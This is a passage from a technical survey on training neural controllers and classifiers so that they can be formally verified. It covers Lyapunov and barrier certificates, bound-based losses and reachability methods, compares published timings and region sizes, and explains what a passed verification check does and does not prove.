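α,β-CROWN normally starts from the whole state space and makes its own cuts. Shi and colleagues modified it to load the final training boxes instead. This does not weaken the proof, because the verifier still has to prove the condition on every box and the boxes leave no gaps.

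The next table compares CT-BaB with a 2024 counterexample-guided method by Yang and others. "Region" is the region of attraction as a share of the state box, calculated from the published volumes. With output feedback, the controller does not receive the full state and has to estimate it. In the quadrotor version, four of the eight dimensions describe the drone and four describe the estimation errors.

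| System | Dimensions | Yang: check | Yang: region | CT-BaB: check from scratch | CT-BaB: check with boxes | CT-BaB: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 41% | 12 s | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 25 s | 33% | 12 s | 2.2 s | 79% |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 39 s | 51% | 19 s | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 34 s | 29% | 17 s | 3.6 s | 39% |
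| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 s | 27% | 49 s | 5.3 s | 52% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | – | 68 s | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | – | 109 s | 16 s | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 0.06% | 144 s | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.0007% | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

For the six-dimensional quadrotor, the check is 80 times as fast as Yang's, and the region has about 16 times the volume and is about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. With output feedback, the check is 11 times as fast, and the region has 164 times the volume and is about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. On systems other than the pendulum and path tracking, Shi and colleagues set the size term to target 10% of the box, but the regions for the last three systems are far smaller than that.

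The six-dimensional controller is much easier to verify even without the loaded boxes. The fivefold speed-up in the tutorial by Li and colleagues may come from an earlier version of the work. α,β-CROWN could not verify the eight-dimensional controller from scratch in 12 hours. Training had adjusted the weights to tighten the bounds on the loaded boxes, so a verifier that splits the input region elsewhere probably loses part of the benefit.

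A controller trained this way may also be easy for one verifier to check but hard for others. Ladner and colleagues report that the quadrotor controller in the 2026 competition, which all but two of the tools failed to verify, came from CT-BaB, with a small ReLU network in place of the equations of motion.

#### Boxes and training time

| System | Training time | Boxes at start | Boxes at end | Proved at end of training | Further boxes in final check |
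|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 1.7 min | 58,080 | 68,686 | 99.9993% | 12 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 11 min | 58,080 | 2.3 million | 99.91% | 14,196 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 3.3 min | 40,400 | 0.6 million | 98.4% | 60,079 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 15 min | 40,400 | 1.3 million | 99.6% | 78,144 |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 12 min | 19,200 | 3.4 million | 99.7% | 134,187 |
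| Cart-pole | 49 min | 12,480 | 3.8 million | 99.95% | 17,940 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 1 h | 46,336 | 19 million | 95.6% | 41 million |
| Quadrotor | 1.5 h | 46,336 | 29 million | 95.6% | 154 million |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 2 h | 44,032 | 20 million | 94.0% | 2.7 billion |

Nearly all the work remaining after training goes into the unproved boxes. For the last system, α,β-CROWN examined an average of more than 2,000 smaller boxes for each unproved box. Under ART, leaving these boxes unproved would have counted as a failure, since the loss would still have been above zero.

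Loading the boxes moves work from the check into training, so the total time is a fairer measure than the time for the check alone. On the six-dimensional quadrotor, Yang's method trains in eight minutes and takes 1.24 hours in total, compared with 1.51 hours for CT-BaB. CT-BaB is faster on the hardest problem, output feedback, where it takes 2.8 hours in total compared with 9.0 for Yang's method. It is also faster overall on two of the three smaller systems for which Shi and colleagues give totals. CT-BaB proves a larger region on every system where the table allows a comparison.

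All of these controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer, and no system has more than eight dimensions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that verification can still fail after training, and that further training may not help if there are too many dimensions. They suggest that training could also split on hidden neurons, as verifiers already do for images.

### Training in a box that grows

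Splitting tightens the bounds inside a fixed box, but a region of attraction cannot extend beyond the box, so splitting cannot compensate for a box that is too small. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) start with a small box and enlarge it during training.

The first stage needs an estimate of which states settle at the resting point. For this the team uses a function from the work of the mathematician Zubov. If x(t) is the path that starts at x, one version is

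W(x) = tanh( a · ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt ), integrated over all t ≥ 0

The integral adds up the state's distance from the resting point, raised to the power p, along the whole path. It is finite for paths that settle quickly enough and infinite for paths that never settle, in which case W is set to 1. The region of attraction is therefore the set of states where W is below 1. For example, in a one-dimensional system whose state x changes at the rate −x + x³, paths that start between −1 and 1 settle at 0, while paths that start further out grow without bound. With a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives W(x) = x²/(2 − x²), which rises from 0 at the resting point to 1 at x = −1 and x = 1.

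Training makes the network V resemble W. The method follows each path for a short time and uses V to estimate the rest, which avoids simulating every path until it settles. Each training step uses some states with V below a level c and others with V close to 1. Training only on states inside the current estimated region would not push the region to grow, and training only on states outside it could make it collapse.

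The program periodically simulates paths from inside the estimated region. It then enlarges the box to include the farthest states on the paths that settle, plus a margin. A second stage removes counterexamples found by an attack, as in the counterexample loop.

Both stages were necessary for the cart-pole. Training with only the first stage produced a controller that failed formal verification, although all its simulated paths settled. No controller passed even the simulation test when training used only the second stage, or when random sampling replaced the Zubov-based sampling.

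#### Larger regions, weaker checks

Li and colleagues retrained CT-BaB with five random seeds per system and compared the volumes of the regions. The box volumes below are calculated from the boxes that Shi's team used.

| System | CT-BaB's box | CT-BaB's region | Two-stage region | Check of the two-stage region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 576 | 488 | 2,947 | proved in 4 s |
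| Path tracking, large torque | 36 | 15 | 122 | proved in 4 s |
| Cart-pole | 16 | 0.9 | 306 | proved in 21 h |
| Quadrotor, 6 dimensions | 5,429 | 45 | 6.6 million | attack found nothing |
| Quadrotor, 12 dimensions | – | – | 1.2 billion | a million simulated paths settled |

In every row with both figures, the two-stage region is larger than CT-BaB's entire box, so the fixed box did limit CT-BaB. The comparison is inexact because CT-BaB uses discrete time and the two-stage method uses continuous time.

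The experiment also shows that CT-BaB's success depends on the random seed. It succeeded with all five seeds on only one of the nine systems, and with only one seed on the cart-pole. The two-stage method passed each system's check with every seed. Two researchers worked on both methods, so it seems unlikely that CT-BaB was rerun carelessly.

But the large regions are much harder to verify. In continuous time, the verifier must bound the derivatives of V multiplied by the system's motion, and linear bounds on such products are loose. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours and proved only that paths starting where V is at most 0.2 never leave that set. For the twelve-dimensional quadrotor, longer attacks often still found counterexamples.

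Where formal verification succeeded, it proved that V decreases between two levels, c₁ and c₂. Every path that starts below c₂ must then enter the small set below c₁, although it need not reach the resting point. If the verifier finds a counterexample near either level, it moves that level just far enough to exclude the counterexample. The boxes it has already proved stay proved, because the band between the levels only gets narrower. For the two-dimensional systems, the whole check took three to four seconds, while dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours.

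The two-stage method does not train on bounds, so its networks may be harder to verify than necessary. Combining its growing box with CT-BaB's bound loss would be a natural next step, but neither paper tests the combination.

### Noise, barriers and long horizons

Kong and colleagues apply the bound loss to systems with random disturbances. Their certificate V has to satisfy four conditions:

- V is never negative.
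- V is at most 1 on the starting states.
- V is at least β on the unsafe states.
- V is expected to fall at every state outside the goal and unsafe sets.

The probability of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state is then at least 1 − 1/β. With β = 10, for example, it is at least 90%.

As with ART, a loss of zero proves that all the conditions hold. At regular intervals, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells to limit their number. Kong and colleagues put the practical limit of this approach at about five dimensions. For more dimensions, up to at least ten, they offer a method based on random samples, which shows with high confidence that the conditions hold outside a small set of states but gives no guarantee inside it.

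Barrier functions pose a different difficulty, because part of the region to check moves during training. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, train a function B that is positive on unsafe states and zero or negative on starting states. B must also decrease along every path wherever B = 0, but every weight update shifts the states where this applies. Their program therefore finds those states again in each training iteration by splitting the state space and discarding the parts where B cannot be zero. The loss then penalises any remaining part where the bounds allow B to rise.

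The paper reports that its method succeeded with all ten random seeds on 13 benchmark systems with up to nine dimensions. On an eight-dimensional linear system, it averaged 1.0 seconds, compared with 47.7 for the counterexample-guided tool Fossil, which succeeded with eight of the ten seeds. The paper calls Fossil consistently slower, but by its own figures Fossil was faster on four of the 13 systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19.

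The perfect success rate also depends on choosing suitable settings for each system. For a three-dimensional polynomial system, one network never succeeded when the program split the state space in a single round, but always succeeded with two rounds of the same number of splits. The same change raised the success rate of a deeper network on a harder two-dimensional system from 0% to 90%.

When there are too many inputs to split them all, splitting only a few can help. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) tests this on a quadrotor by bounding all the states the drone can reach over many steps. Without splitting, the bounds became infinite on 42% of the continuous-time trajectories. Splitting only the three orientation angles reduced this to 24%. Over the longest horizon, the reachable sets still grew to about six times the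 size of the reference, compared with nearly 19 times without splitting.

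## Making the exact check cheap or unnecessary

Shi's hardest quadrotor controller was trained on millions of boxes, but its final check needed billions more. Training can shorten such a check by leaving the verifier fewer cases to examine. The check may become unnecessary if the training loss is a sound bound on the violation, because a loss of zero then proves the property, as in ART.

### Units that never switch

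A verifier has to split into cases only for unstable ReLUs, whose inputs have a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so making ten of them stable can cut the worst-case number by a factor of about a thousand.

Xiao and others built a training loss on this idea in 2019. A unit is unstable exactly when l·u is negative, so they add the following term for every hidden unit:

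−tanh(1 + l·u)

Lowering this term raises l·u, which moves the two bounds towards the same side of zero. The curve flattens once l·u is well above zero, so the term soon stops affecting units that are already stable. Xiao's team reported that the loss made verification 4 to 13 times as fast.

Stability restricts what a network can represent. Both hidden units of the running example are unstable on [−1, 1]. A network whose units were all stable there would be linear and could not fit 1.2|x|. But if the region covers only inputs within 0.2 of x = 0.5, the two units receive inputs in [0.3, 0.7] and [−0.7, −0.3], so both are stable and the verifier doesn't need to split either one. The loss is therefore better suited to local robustness, where each region is small, than to properties that cover a controller's whole state space.

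The term also depends on bounds for a particular radius, and a network trained for one radius may be hard to verify at another. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the bounds with an attack. For each training image, the attack looks for a nearby image that changes the inputs to the hidden units as much as possible. Training then increases the cosine similarity between the two sets of inputs, layer by layer.

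They trained digit classifiers for a radius of 0.3 and gave α,β-CROWN up to 120 seconds for each of 1,000 test images. The table shows the results at radius 0.2 for a network with 1.9 million parameters. The last row is for the two losses combined.

| Training | Accuracy | Stable units | Images proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | 99.3% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 113 s |
| ReLU stability | 99.3% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 113 s |
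| Consistency | 99.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% | 68 s |
| ReLU stability and consistency | 98.8% | 78.9% | 88.5% | 16 s |

The combination verified almost every image and lowered accuracy by half a point. On smaller networks, it lowered accuracy by about three points. The comparison is probably unfair to ReLU stability alone, though. Its loss is designed to stabilise units but left fewer of them stable than attack training did, which suggests that its settings were poor for this task.

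Neither loss can prove robustness, since α,β-CROWN still has to check the remaining cases. There can be too many to check even when most units are stable. At radius 0.3, 52.5% of the units in the large network trained for consistency were stable, but α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any image.

### Sparse weights and weights of one sign

Xiao's team also found that networks with many zero weights are easier to verify. Each zero removes a term from the solver's linear constraints. It also removes a term from the sum |W|·r that sets the radius of an interval, so the bounds become tighter and more units are stable. Designers usually obtain sparse networks by penalising the size of the weights and then setting the smallest to zero. A 2024 method instead uses mixed-integer programming to make a trained network sparser, but Liu and colleagues think this takes too much computation for large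 networks.

The signs of the weights matter too. *T4V* (Lin, Ivanov and colleagues) shows that interval bounds lose less precision when all the weights in a layer have the same sign. Its example of mixed signs is a layer that rotates a small square by 45 degrees, which needs both positive and negative weights. Interval arithmetic encloses the tilted square in an upright one √2 times as wide. After eight such layers, the true square is back where it started, but the interval bound is 16 times as wide.

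They therefore add a penalty on negative weights to the training loss. Banning negative weights entirely would be too restrictive, because the output of a ReLU network with only positive weights can never fall when an input rises, so the network could not represent the V of the running example. In their tests on digits and CIFAR-10, a mild penalty made verification considerably easier and slightly reduced accuracy and robustness, while a strong penalty severely reduced both.

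### Fewer pieces along a barrier

For a barrier function, the verifier can ignore most of the network's linear pieces. The main condition concerns only states where the function is zero, so only pieces that touch this boundary matter. Take b(x) = 1 − |x|, positive on the safe side, for a system whose state changes at the rate −x. At the boundary points, −1 and 1, b rises at a rate of 1, so no path can leave the safe side. The fold at x = 0 needs no check because it is not on the boundary.

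Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, train such functions for systems in which a controller can choose an action u, and the state changes at the rate F(x) + G(x)·u. On a piece where b has the constant gradient c, every boundary state x needs a permitted action u with

c·(F(x) + G(x)·u) ≥ 0

Where several pieces meet on the boundary, the action must also lead into a piece on which b does not decrease. b must be negative at every unsafe state.

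To reduce the number of boundary pieces, SEEV penalises differences between activation patterns. A pattern is a list of ones and zeros, which has no slope, so training uses a smooth version φ(x) that lists 1/(1 + e^(−kz)) for every hidden unit, where z is the unit's input. The program takes the training states where b is close to zero, sorts them into clusters, and adds the average of

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²

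over all pairs x, x′ in the same cluster. The clusters leave distant parts of the boundary free to have different patterns, so the boundary can still bend.

After training, the verifier finds the boundary pieces as follows:

1. Draw a line from a starting state to an unsafe state. Since b changes sign along it, the line must cross the boundary, and the crossing gives the first piece.
2. Flip the state of one hidden unit at a time. A linear program decides whether the resulting pattern belongs to a neighbouring piece that also touches the boundary.
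3. Repeat step 2 for every new piece until no more appear.
4. Check the conditions on each piece and wherever pieces meet. Try simple sufficient conditions first, and solve the full nonlinear problem only where they fail.

The next table shows the number of boundary pieces without the penalty and with the strongest penalty. Relative coverage compares how much of the safe region lies on the safe side of each barrier.

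| System | Dimensions | Hidden units | Pieces without penalty | Pieces with penalty | Relative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 2 layers of 8 | 26 | 13 | 1.006 |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 4 layers of 8 | 40 | 13 | 0.937 |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 4 layers of 16 | 156 | 64 | 1.038 |
| Spacecraft docking | 6 | 2 layers of 8 | 2,868 | 418 | 1 |
| Spacecraft docking | 6 | 4 layers of 8 | 6,371 | 627 | 1 |

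The worst loss of coverage was about 6%, and on the spacecraft, where the reduction matters most, there was none.

Zhang and colleagues timed SEEV's verifier against others on the same networks, but did not measure how much time the penalty saves. For a spacecraft barrier with 4,918 boundary pieces, SEEV took 60 seconds and an earlier exact method took 299 seconds. For an eight-dimensional system with 3,984 pieces, SEEV took 22 seconds, while the earlier method, dReal and Z3 all ran for more than three hours without finishing. If the time is proportional to the number of pieces, the penalty would shorten the check of the largest spacecraft network in the table from about 78 seconds to 8.

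The enumeration alone proves the property, so the training loss does not have to reach zero. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program retrains on it. Step 2 needs one linear program per hidden unit for every piece. That is manageable for a single piece, but there can be so many pieces that the verifier times out and proves nothing. For the spacecraft network with two layers, doubling the width from 8 to 16 units raised the count from 2,753 to 204,175 under a weak penalty. The strongest penalty reduced the 16-unit count to 13,930.

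### Pushing the exact output set out of danger

SEEV's penalty makes a network easier to check but doesn't make it safe. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) instead computes the exact set of outputs that a region of inputs can produce, and trains the network to move this set away from the unsafe outputs.

They describe the sets as hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope contains all points of the form

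c + G·z + H·s

where c is a centre, the entries of z lie between −1 and 1, the entries of s are −1 or 1, and linear equations connect z and s. The numbers in z sweep out a convex shape, and each switch in s can select a different one, so 20 switches can describe a union of about a million convex shapes. One switch and four continuous numbers suffice to describe a ReLU exactly. The description therefore grows linearly with the number of neurons, whereas a list of the network's linear pieces can grow exponentially.

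The intersection of the output set and the unsafe set is also a hybrid zonotope, and the network is safe if this intersection is empty. To measure how far the sets overlap, Chung and Kousik allow the entries of z to lie between −r and r, and find the smallest r at which the intersection contains a point. If this r is above 1, the original sets do not intersect.

In the running example, the outputs for x in [−1, 1] fill the interval from 0 to w, and the unsafe set is the interval from 1.5 to 2.5. If we describe each interval by its centre and radius, the smallest r is (4 − w)/(w + 1). This is 0.67 at w = 2, so the intervals overlap, and 1.27 at w = 1.2, so they are apart. Minimising the loss 1 − r therefore lowers w, and a negative loss proves that the network is safe.

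In a real network, finding r requires solving a mixed-integer program, whose solution gives no useful gradient because the switches can stay the same when the weights change slightly. Chung and Kousik therefore let each switch take any value between −1 and 1 during training and solve the resulting linear program, with a small smoothing term. The relaxed value can differ from the true one, so they do not treat the training loss as a proof. Every ten iterations they solve the mixed-integer program, and they stop training when the solution shows that the intersection is empty.

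The relaxed loss could sometimes replace the mixed-integer check, although they don't use it this way. Relaxing the switches can lower the smallest r but never raise it, so if the linear program is solved exactly and its value is above 1, the sets are apart. Otherwise, the sets may or may not be apart, and the mixed-integer check would still be necessary.

For networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer, training took 1.3 seconds with 10 hidden units, 13 seconds with 20 and 18 seconds with 30. The researchers' previous method, which listed the convex pieces one by one, took 0.8 seconds with 10 units and 947 seconds with 20, and failed with 30. The largest test used three hidden layers of 30 units, an input region made of seven polygons and an unsafe set made of three. It took 490 seconds, including 250 seconds for the two mixed-integer checks. Each linear program took less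 than 0.1 seconds.

The mixed-integer check is the bottleneck, because its worst-case running time doubles with every added neuron. If training never separates the sets, it ends without a proof, and Chung and Kousik acknowledge that this can happen even when a safe network exists. In their experiments, they first fitted each network to a function, then trained it only to avoid the unsafe set. They did not report how well it still fitted the function afterwards, and a network with a constant safe output would have passed their test.

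### A loss that proves a barrier

The barrier training that Kranzlmüller and colleagues published in 2026 comes closer to removing the separate check. Its loss has three parts, one for each condition on the barrier B:

- max(0, ε − lower bound of B on the unsafe states)
- max(0, upper bound of B on the starting states)
- Σᵢ max(0, upper bound of B's rate of change on part i + ε)

The parts i cover every state where B might be zero, and ε is a small positive number. All the bounds are guaranteed, so a total of zero proves all three conditions, and training can stop without running a verifier.

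In a small example, the state x of a system on [0, 3] changes at the rate −x, the starting states are [0, 0.5], the unsafe states are [2, 3], and B(x) = x − 1. B is at least 1 on the unsafe states and at most −0.5 on the starting states, so the first two parts of the loss are zero. If the program cuts [0, 3] into four equal intervals, only [0.75, 1.5] can contain a zero of B. B changes at the rate −x there, which is at most −0.75, so the third part of the loss is also zero, and the program does not have to find the exact zero of B at x = 1.

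In general, the program encloses the states, the gradient of B and the system's motion in zonotopes or boxes, then multiplies the enclosures of the gradient and the motion to bound B's rate of change. The table gives average times in seconds over ten random seeds for some of the 13 test systems. SynNBC, like Fossil, alternates between training and verification.

| System | Dimensions | Set-based training | Fossil | SynNBC |
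|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 (7 of 10 succeeded) | 6.3 |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 (8 of 10 succeeded) | 25.6 |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Polynomial | 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| With an exponential term | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 | not supported |
| With sine terms | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | not supported |

SynNBC succeeded with every seed on five of the 13 systems and was faster than set-based training on two of those five. Kranzlmüller's team list a 0% success rate for it on the other eight, but seven of those have non-polynomial dynamics or several starting or unsafe sets, which SynNBC cannot handle. The eighth has a curved unsafe region that does not fit tightly into a box. The results show that set-based training covers more kinds of system, but they do not show that SynNBC is unreliable on the systems it supports.

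The high-dimensional results also don't show that the method can train curved barriers in eight or nine dimensions. For every system with more than three dimensions, B was a single linear layer, so its boundary was flat and its bounds involved no activation functions. A flat boundary was enough for these systems. Without a hidden layer, every run on the four-dimensional linear system succeeded in about a second. With a hidden layer of eight units, the same system took between 47 and 362 seconds on average, depending on how the program split the state space, and between four and nine of the ten runs succeeded.

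Kranzlmüller's team prove that the time for one training iteration grows linearly with the number of parts and polynomially with the width of the network. They take the number of parts as given, but it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the program splits. For the eight- and nine-dimensional systems, the program split only two dimensions.

If the loss stays above zero, training gives neither a proof nor a counterexample. The network may be unsuitable, the bounds may be loose, or the system may be unsafe. For the system with an exponential term, a barrier without a hidden layer did not reach zero loss within 10,000 passes, although larger networks did. The designer could still give the last network to a complete verifier, as Shi's team do with their controllers, but the published method doesn't include this step.

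### Reachable sets as a guide

A loss can use guaranteed bounds without ever proving anything by its value. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, train a controller to steer a vehicle to a goal past obstacles. CROWN starts from a box of possible starting states and calculates a box that must contain every next state. Repeating this gives a chain of boxes, one per time step. The loss rewards boxes near the goal and penalises boxes that overlap an obstacle, along with

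Σₜ (volume of box t)

The volume term makes the controller easier to verify. Raising its weight from 0.05 to 4 barely changed how a simulated vehicle behaved but made CROWN's boxes much smaller. In another test, all the simulated paths of a linear controller avoided the obstacles, but CROWN could not prove the controller safe because one of the boxes overlapped an obstacle. For a neural controller with three hidden layers, none of the boxes did.

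These losses do not end at zero because they include the distance to the goal, which is positive for any vehicle that starts elsewhere. One run levelled off at 1,293, and training for a six-dimensional quadrotor stopped at 2,382. The proof comes from a final check that every box in the chain is clear of the obstacles, which takes only one more CROWN calculation. If a box overlaps an obstacle, the designer needs a tighter verifier or more training.

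A chain of boxes covers only a fixed number of steps, 20 for the quadrotor. To extend the proof to all later times, Chaudhury and colleagues add a term that penalises changes between successive late boxes. In one run, box 23 lay inside box 22, so a vehicle that enters box 22 cannot leave it. But box 22 was 5.5 units long and the goal region was only 1 unit wide, so the result proves only that the vehicle stays near the goal.

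The amount of calculation grows linearly with the number of time steps. Its looseness can build up from one box to the next. The volume term counteracts this, but the experiments cover at most six dimensions and 40 steps.

### Building the constraint into the network

The most direct way to enforce a constraint is to correct the output. If the running example returned min(w|x|, 1.5), it would satisfy its property for every w, with no verifier and no safety loss. For more complicated constraints, the correction has to find the nearest allowed output, which can be slow. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) tested this on classifiers that give each item several labels but must never give certain pairs of labels together. Correcting every output made the classifiers up to 8,192 times slower.

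SMLE moves most of this work into training. It treats the network as a large first part h, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer g. Between them it inserts a clipping step:

z = max(lower(x), min(upper(x), h(x)))

The limits lower(x) and upper(x) are two small trainable functions, which may be constants. For any h, z stays between these limits, so the check only has to consider g and the limits. The check may report a violation that cannot occur, because it also considers values of z that h never produces, but it cannot miss a real one.

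After each gradient step, the program searches for a counterexample within the limits. It then makes the smallest change to g that satisfies the constraint at the stored counterexamples. Once ordinary training has finished, it repeats the search and the correction until a search finds no counterexample, which proves that g satisfies the constraint everywhere within the limits.

Suppose h(x) is |x|, the limits are 0 and 1, and g multiplies by w. The output cannot exceed w, even for inputs outside [−1, 1]. If a gradient step leaves w at 2 and only w may change, the correction reduces it to 1.5. But if the clipping applies to the two hidden units separately, the check has to allow for both being 1 at once, and the correction reduces w to 0.75. Interval bounds lose precision in the same way. SMLE can reduce this loss by narrowing the limits, which are trainable.

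Francobaldi and Lombardi tested SMLE on artificial regression tasks, on 25 time series where successive predictions must not differ too much, and on five sets of labelled data. The final search succeeded for every network they reported, and the networks took about twice as long to run as ordinary ones. Their accuracy was usually close to that of the alternatives, but slightly lower overall. Ordinary networks trained on corrected data still broke the rule on more than half of the test inputs under the hardest artificial constraints.

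The check hardly depends on the size of h, which is SMLE's main advantage over verifying the whole network, but it does depend on the small functions, the constraint and the length of z. For linear inequalities, the search is a mixed-integer program and the correction is a quadratic program. Mutually exclusive labels make both mixed-integer problems. If the final loop reaches its iteration limit, there is no guarantee. Francobaldi and Lombardi also exclude local robustness, because a guarantee around a fixed set of examples would not cover new ones.

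## What a passed check proves

With SMLE, ART or a complete verifier run after training, a passed check proves that, for the final weights, every input in X gives an output in Y. The proof doesn't depend on how the weights were trained, so a logically unsound training loss can't invalidate it. Any later change to the weights requires a new check. For a controller, so does any change to V or the model of the drone, because the verifier analysed both.

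To get from "verified" to "safe", the designer also has to accept several premises:

- The condition that the verifier checked, which concerns a single moment, implies safety at all later times.
- The system starts inside the region that the proof covers.
- The equations in the check describe the real system well enough.
- The device computes the same outputs as the network that the verifier analysed.
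- No bug in the verifier affected the answer.
- The property rules out the harm that the designer wants to prevent.

### From one step to all later times

For a system that moves in discrete steps, the verifier proves that every state x in the box B satisfies one of two conditions: either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) is in B. Let S be the set of states in B where V is below ρ. Li and colleagues prove that the system never leaves S, and a standard Lyapunov theorem adds that it converges. The whole argument is short:

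1. Start from any state x₀ in S. Since V(x₀) is below ρ, the other condition must hold.
2. The next state x₁ is therefore in B, and V(x₁) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x₀) < ρ. So x₁ is also in S.
3. The same reasoning applies to x₁, then to x₂, and so on. The state stays in S forever, and V(xₜ) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ·V(x₀).
4. This bound tends to zero. Draw any small ball around the resting point. In the rest of the box, V is continuous and positive, so it has a positive minimum m. Once V(xₜ) is below m, the state must be inside the ball. The ball can be as small as we like, so the state converges to the resting point.

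With κ = 0.1, for example, V falls below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps.

The requirement that g(x) is in B is easy to overlook. Without it, a state could jump out of the box to a point where V is low but the verifier checked nothing, and the next step could lead anywhere. The tutorial by Li and colleagues opens with a simplified code example that omits this requirement, so passing the check in that example alone would not prove stability.

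The same calculation shows what a numerical tolerance costs. If the verifier proves only V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ε, then repeating the step gives

V(xₜ) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ·V(x₀) + ε/κ

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and κ = 0.1, the state still never leaves S if ρ is at least 10⁻⁵. However, the proof shows only that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, not that it reaches zero.

#### Continuous time

A continuous path has no next state to check, so the verifier must also check the faces of the box. The system must not move outwards at any point on a face where V is at most c₂. Between the levels c₁ and c₂, V must fall at a rate of at least κ·V. If both conditions hold, a path that starts at V = c₂ reaches V = c₁ within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ units of time, which is about 46 if c₂ = 1, c₁ = 0.01 and κ = 0.1.

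As with the two-stage method, the check excludes the small neighbourhood of the resting point where V is below c₁, so a path could circle there forever. Li and colleagues still regard the result as essentially a proof that every state with V below c₂ is in the region of attraction, because the excluded set is small in practice. This guarantee may be good enough for a drone that only has to hover near a point.

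For a barrier function h, the verifier proves that h changes at a rate of at least −α·h wherever h is zero or positive. Multiply h by e^(αt). The rate of change of the product is e^(αt) times (rate of h + α·h), which is never negative, so the product never falls. This gives

h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−αt)·h(x(0))

If h is positive at the start of a path, it can approach zero along the path but never reach it. The box must contain the whole safe set, or a path could leave through a side of the box while h was still positive.

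Some barrier checks, such as the one in SEEV, require only that at least one permitted action satisfies the inequality at each state. Passing such a check proves that a safe action always exists, but not that the controller will choose it.

### Infinite-time safety for collision avoidance

Lyapunov and barrier functions usually have to be found anew for each network, but for many systems control engineers have already proved which actions are safe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse such proofs. Their method, VerSAILLE, has four steps:

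1. Describe the system in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. In place of the network, put a control envelope, which is a rule that lists every permitted action in each state.
2. Prove in a theorem prover that any controller that obeys the envelope keeps the system safe forever. The proof uses an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves.
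3. Turn the envelope into a formula that relates the state to the chosen action.
4. Verify that the network's action satisfies this formula at every state in the invariant.

If the last step succeeds, the network is one of the controllers that the existing proof covers. For a car following another, the envelope always permits full braking, and it permits milder actions only when they leave enough room. The model assumes the controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds, so the proof also covers the motion between decisions.

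The formulas usually contain polynomials and many nested clauses, but ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions in a simple format. A second method, Mosaic, handles these formulas by enclosing each polynomial between linear pieces and dividing the inputs so that the verifier nnenum never explores the same region twice. Each counterexample that nnenum finds lies in a region where the network is linear, and a solver for polynomial arithmetic decides whether that region contains a real violation. In the collision-avoidance study, a straightforward rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion separate questions, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

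That study examined networks that issue climb or descend advisories to pilots. Each network has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advisory determines which network is used. Teuber and colleagues proved infinite-time safety for two of the eight previous advisories, "do not climb" and "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one case, the network issued a climb advisory and then reversed it, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

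The two proofs apply only when the other aircraft flies level and the encounter starts inside the invariant, and they don't cover "clear of conflict" advisories. When Teuber and colleagues dropped the assumption of level flight, they found counterexamples for both networks they had proved safe.

### When the model is wrong

Verifying a network cannot show that other aircraft fly level, or that a drone obeys the equations in its model. In the quadrotor questions that Ladner and colleagues describe, a small network replaces even those equations, so a proof shows only that the controller stabilises an approximation of them.

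A designer can allow for such errors by treating them as disturbances. Suppose that the model error, together with wind and other outside influences, can raise V by at most ν in one step, so that

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ν

A theorem in the tutorial by Li and colleagues shows that the state never leaves S if ν/κ is at most ρ, provided the verifier also checks that every possible next state is in the box. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, ν can be as large as 0.1. But V might never fall below ν/κ, so the drone can keep moving around its resting point.

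Someone still has to justify the value of ν. The neural abstractions of Edwards and colleagues have a proven bound on how far they differ from a set of equations, but only measurements can show how far a real drone, with worn propellers and a changing load, departs from those equations.

Including disturbances in the check can also expose weaknesses that simulation misses. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in randomly changing wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because of unlikely gusts.

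### Listed points and whole regions

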